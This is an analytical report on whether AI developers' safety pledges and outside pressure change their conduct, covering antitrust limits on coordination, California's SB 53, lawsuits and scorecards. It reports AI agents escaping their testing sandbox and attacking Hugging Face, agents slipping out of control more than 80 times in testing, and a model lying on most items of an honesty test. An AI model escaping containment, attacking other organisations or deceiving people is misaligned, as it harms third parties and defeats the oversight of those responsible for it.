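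Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both could be right, because they may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. It is fairly safe legally for companies to share a method for catching dangerous requests, but not to agree to postpone their next models. Amodei wrote in September that only "some forms" of coordination would be legally challenging and need government support.

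Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). An exemption broad enough to cover agreements on the speed of development could also protect agreements to keep prices high or shut out a newcomer. Guidance carries less of that risk, but it would not stop private customers from suing.

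The law thus discourages the most useful kind of promise, an offer to slow down if rivals do the same. Only a conditional offer protects a company from losing its place, but it comes much closer to inviting an agreement than a promise to slow down whatever others do. Trump's signature on the accord does not exempt the companies either. The cleanest solution is for Congress to set the limit itself, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. This gave Amodei one good reason to move from proposing coordination in September to proposing legislation in November.

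### Developers outside the circle

All six companies that signed the accord are American, and Chinese developers are not far behind them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. If the American companies all stopped and Chinese ones continued at the same speed, the Americans would lose their lead in public models in roughly three months. It would take longer if the Americans' unreleased models were further ahead, or if Chinese developers depended on learning from American models and slowed down when those stopped improving.

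The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the world needs an international deal. A US law would solve the antitrust problem and bind any American company that refused to join, but it could not bind developers in China.

At least one Chinese company signed the Seoul commitments, which suggests that Chinese companies are not all indifferent to safety. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauded. The hotline would let each side tell the other about an accident, but it wouldn't limit what either side does.

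Amodei's offer to China may also be less attractive than his offer to OpenAI. He wants international coordination while keeping American export controls on China, and he wrote that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A Chinese company could reasonably conclude that it was being asked to stay second. An agreement that freezes everyone's position most benefits whoever is ahead, so the leaders may have to give the followers something in return, such as access to chips or to the strongest models. Amodei opposes relaxing chip controls because he fears what authoritarian governments would do with powerful AI, which may be a good reason but leaves him with less to offer.

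### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma?

Whether rivals respond to one another's commitments seems to depend on how much they give up by restraining themselves. For frameworks and audits, the evidence fits an assurance game reasonably well. Companies adopted them when their rivals did, and none seems to have gained much by holding out.

Neither payoff table explains why companies make short delays. In both games, a company that expects its rivals to race should race too, but OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic postponed its training in November, apparently without waiting for any rival to do the same. Perhaps spending a few weeks on security is worthwhile whatever rivals do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case.

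It is hard to tell whether a long slowdown would be a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. The companies' leaders say they would prefer to slow down together, but they would say that in either game. Their requests for shared rules and legislation fit a prisoner's dilemma slightly better, since trust alone would be enough in an assurance game. But a company that wanted joint restraint and distrusted even one rival would ask for the same rules. Planning for a prisoner's dilemma is safer, because penalties and inspections would work in either game.

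Anthropic's delay offers a partial test. If evaluators confirmed that Anthropic had really stopped pretraining, and OpenAI or Google then postponed a large training run without having had an accident, this would be the first good evidence that one developer's restraint encourages restraint in others. If they used the time to overtake Anthropic, that would be evidence against it. But six weeks may be too short to tell, because a company can't easily reschedule a training run it planned months ago.

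A company could learn more about its rivals by making a written offer. It could publish a promise to limit its training for six months from a fixed date if its two closest rivals signed the same terms, admitted the same evaluators and accepted the same penalty for cheating. It would need government approval to do this safely. A rival that refused to sign would probably prefer the race to joint restraint. One that accepted everything except the evaluators and the penalty would look very much like a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

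## Does outside pressure change what companies do?

Since 2025, campaigners have repeatedly accused AI developers of breaking published promises, and the companies have mostly responded with explanations. The largest changes of 2026 came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the employees who called for a slower race cited danger rather than broken promises. Promises have had more effect through the law, since legislators have based statutes on them and California is now using OpenAI's public assurances against the company in court.

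### Google's late safety report

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without publishing the results of its safety tests. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that critics thought this broke Google's promises to the US government and at the Seoul summit. Google had agreed in the White House pledges to publish a report on every significant new model. But the pledge gave no deadline, so it was hard to say when a late report broke it.

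Google published its first report almost a month after the release, and the report did not mention any testing by outsiders. When reporters asked whether governments had taken part in the testing, Google would not tell them, although the Seoul signatories had promised to be open about this.

In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, accuses the company of violating the Seoul commitments. On 29 August the group published an open letter on the subject. According to TIME, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed it, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025) reports that they wanted Google to clarify its commitments on releasing models and working with government testers, and to set a timetable for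 its safety evaluations.

The letter came four months after Google's report, so it cannot have prompted the report. The press coverage in April may have led Google to publish sooner, though Google may have been about to publish anyway. The letter did lead Google to acknowledge that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, only after the public could use it. The late testing matters more than the late report, because testing a model after its release cannot prevent a dangerous release.

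Google seems to have repeated the lapse later on a smaller scale. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a week in which users apparently had access to an unannounced Google model while the company pointed to its evaluation of the previous one. The campaign embarrassed Google, and campaigners could quote the company's promise, but neither the campaign nor the promise seems to have made it a rule that Google publishes test results before users get access to a model.

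### The first complaints under California's law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which gave OpenAI's critics stronger grounds for complaint. The law's first public test came within weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex.

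OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on any model that posed a "high" cybersecurity risk, meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Sam Altman said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach that level, but the Midas Project found no sign that the safeguards were in place.

OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and it judged that this one could not. It admitted it had no definitive test of that ability and relied on proxies. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the public rankings for independent work. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

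So OpenAI kept the text and reinterpreted it. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or fine had become public by early December. Because of the complaint, OpenAI had to defend its reading in public, but it stood by the release.

The Midas Project made another, simpler accusation in September. In May OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no tiers in the safety reports for any of the three major releases since then. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and pointed to tests under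 its older Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face attack had just demonstrated.

Anyone can look for a tier in a document, so this promise is much easier to check than the one in February. Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately. Three releases were each missing tiers for four dangers, or 12 tiers in total. Even if a court treated each missing tier as a separate violation and imposed the maximum fine, OpenAI would pay $12 million.

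OpenAI's May document may also have weakened its Preparedness Framework. In February the Midas Project could argue that the law bound OpenAI to that framework. OpenAI now describes the framework as the foundation of its approach and the May document as the one that addresses regulation. If courts accept this division, the framework's older, more detailed promises may fall outside the duty to comply, as Anthropic's RSP probably does. Companies could respond to enforcement by moving their more demanding promises out of the document the law enforces.

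### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

The attack in July led outsiders to examine another of OpenAI's published risk thresholds. The company had rated GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, as a "high" cybersecurity risk, one level below "critical". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if escaping onto the internet and attacking another company did not count as critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Another expert thought the definition might require a more severe kind of break-in, according to Fortune (2026).

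OpenAI rated its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as critical. Critics can't take much credit for the rating, because Astra was more capable than the previous model and may have earned it anyway. At the end of September, the company also scrapped the release of a newer Astra model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). This was a real sacrifice, but the company judged the model by a standard that outsiders could not have applied themselves.

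By then OpenAI was under pressure from several directions. On 4 August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to the company, criticising it for failing to confirm that its testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The accident had also alarmed OpenAI itself. By late August it had paused one stage of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was on hold. An accident this serious gives managers, officials and critics the same reason to act at the same time, so it is very hard to say how much the published promises added.

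### California's suit

The state's lawsuit of 16 November does rely on what OpenAI told the public. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly made misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Deception would have been harder to allege if OpenAI had said nothing about its testing. The office also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

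The state also argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers the community. This claim does not depend on broken promises, so it would remain if a court decided that OpenAI had misled nobody. The state brought the deception claim under California's general unfair competition law, which long predates AI.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The law makes developers report safety incidents to a state emergency office within 15 days, but only if the incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. It also exempts the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

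The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people lost and pay $2,500 for each violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It would take 400 of those penalties to equal the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53, so the order to change practices matters more than the penalty unless the court finds a very large number of violations. The attorney general also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

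OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. It says that since July it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. All of this came before the suit, so the suit cannot have caused it. The investigation did produce an important disclosure, because OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office complains that it got little else, but campaigners and journalists had no power to demand even that.

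Other plaintiffs have relied less on companies' promises, or have misread them. Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other groups sued five developers under the same unfair competition law. The introduction to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Outsiders can use a company's forecasts this way as well as its commitments, but doing so may also lead companies to stop disclosing their fears.

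A plaintiff in Hawaii asked for a pause on OpenAI's products there until the company restored its commitment to spend 20% of its resources on safety research (Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* gives his reasons). OpenAI had pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which is far less. The public may remember a promise as bigger than it was, which adds to the company's embarrassment but weakens the legal case against it.

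OpenAI also made some safety commitments directly to attorneys general when it restructured as a profit-making company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises the restructuring, argues that these commitments cover the decisions that went wrong before the attack, such as how to supervise an untested model. Unlike commitments in a blog post, they were made to officials who have lawyers and a continuing interest in whether the company keeps them.

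### Scorecards and trackers

Scorecards let customers and recruits compare companies' conduct. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of nine companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and the institute averaged their grades.

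Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades are judgements by informed people and depend heavily on what companies disclose. A tracker records specific events, such as a release without a safety report, so its findings are narrower but easier to check.

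There is little evidence that either has changed what companies do. Meta may have been responding to a bad grade when it published a fuller framework and rose from sixth place to fourth, but the institute links the new frameworks at Meta and four other companies to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. The institute also urged Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause. Anthropic has not done so, and as the top-ranked company it has little to lose by ignoring the advice.

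Scorecards might influence companies less visibly, by affecting where researchers choose to work. Testing this would require asking recruits what they read before choosing an employer, or comparing companies' conduct before and after a grade change unrelated to new laws.

### Pressure from staff

Employees have more power over developers than most outsiders, but they rarely seem to use it to enforce a promise. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but did not accuse anyone of breaking a promise.

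The employees who signed were not really confronting their managers either, since Amodei signed too, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They demanded government action, so no single company could satisfy them by keeping its word. They also had hardly any promise to cite, because five months earlier Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. The statement helped make talk of a slowdown respectable, and several chief executives endorsed the idea within weeks or months. It did this by showing how many insiders were afraid, rather than by holding a company to a promise.

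Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he warned of human extinction and said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He too appealed to danger and a general standard of responsible conduct more than to a clause in a policy. Public attention to AI risk surged afterwards. Anthropic announced new restraints that autumn, but Amodei attributed them to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, and there is no good evidence that the resignation was decisive.

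Campaigners who rally people around the danger of AI, rather than around a broken promise, can target things that no company has promised to do. But a company can fully agree that AI is dangerous and carry on as before. Published standards are therefore more useful for pressing companies after a scare than for starting one.

### From voluntary frameworks to law

The clearest effect of the voluntary frameworks is on legislation. California now legally requires developers to follow them, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. The New York law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the news site The Paypers.

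The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for developers to have a safety framework. Signing the code is voluntary, but doing so is one way to meet legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure their models and report serious incidents, whether or not they sign the code and whatever their frameworks contain.

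California law lets a company weaken its own framework as long as it does so openly. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than adopting a plan of your choice, changing it as needed, and not violating it or lying about it. New York also lets developers write and revise their own plans. In Europe, a company that loosens its framework must still meet the underlying duties, so officials can object that the new version falls short of them.

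The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made its change, but the law provided no way to stop it.

The Hugging Face attack exposed the gap in this approach, and in August OpenAI itself asked California to fill part of it by extending the law to models still in training and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that the company supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors. Whatever the motive, the accident did more to change OpenAI's position on this point than a year of argument about its promises.

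### Did the pledges delay stronger law?

Some critics think voluntary pledges gave legislators an excuse to do less. There is some evidence for this in California. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test some models for safety before releasing them. Big technology companies, including OpenAI, opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later did not require such tests, and legislators had softened it to overcome industry objections.

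OpenAI also tried to use voluntary agreements as a substitute for state rules. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

But this does not show that the pledges caused the stronger bill to fail. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security, not that voluntary promises had solved the problem. Companies would have lobbied against mandatory testing even without the pledges, and might then have resisted even a requirement to publish a framework.

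The pledges more plausibly changed the kind of law that passed. They gave legislators a ready-made compromise, in which companies choose their own limits and the state requires them to be honest about those limits. Without that option, California might have passed a stricter law or none. Records of what legislators and the governor's staff considered between the two bills would be better evidence than either side has produced.

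### Companies that promise little

Companies that promise more also seem to behave better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the earliest frameworks and have the best grades on the scorecards. This pattern would be expected if promises make outside pressure work, but it doesn't show that the promises had any effect, because companies that care more about safety would probably both promise more and do more.

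xAI is a more revealing case. It published a complete framework in August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline, with an unusually precise rule. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty called MASK, xAI would not deploy it. According to Model Republic, a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The promise was definite and the breach was easy to see. What seems to have been missing was an audience that xAI feared.

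The Chinese developer Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. More than a year after the deadline for publishing a safety framework, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had not published one. Alibaba had no published framework either, yet both companies ranked above xAI, which had one. The institute's reviewers attributed this largely to Chinese regulation. Companies may need to promise less when they face a demanding regulator, and making many promises may not make a company any safer if nobody can embarrass it.

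Campaigners have spent much of their effort on Google and OpenAI, whose promises they could quote. That fits the worry that companies that make commitments are held to account the most, though these two would attract attention anyway because so many people use their products.

### Separating the promise from the scare

OpenAI's missing risk tiers could be a fairly clean test of outside pressure. No accident depends on them, the framework describes them plainly, and OpenAI can supply them without delaying a model by much. If the company starts publishing them after a complaint or an order from the attorney general, the promise will have given outsiders leverage, though over a small matter. If it deletes the tiers from the framework instead, it will have shown how a company can comply with the law by promising less.

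Testing whether outside pressure changes larger decisions requires evidence from inside companies. California's suit could supply some, because the state can demand internal documents if the case goes forward. Those documents might show that managers changed a test or postponed a launch because they feared outside criticism over a published commitment, or that nobody mentioned the commitment until lawyers got involved.
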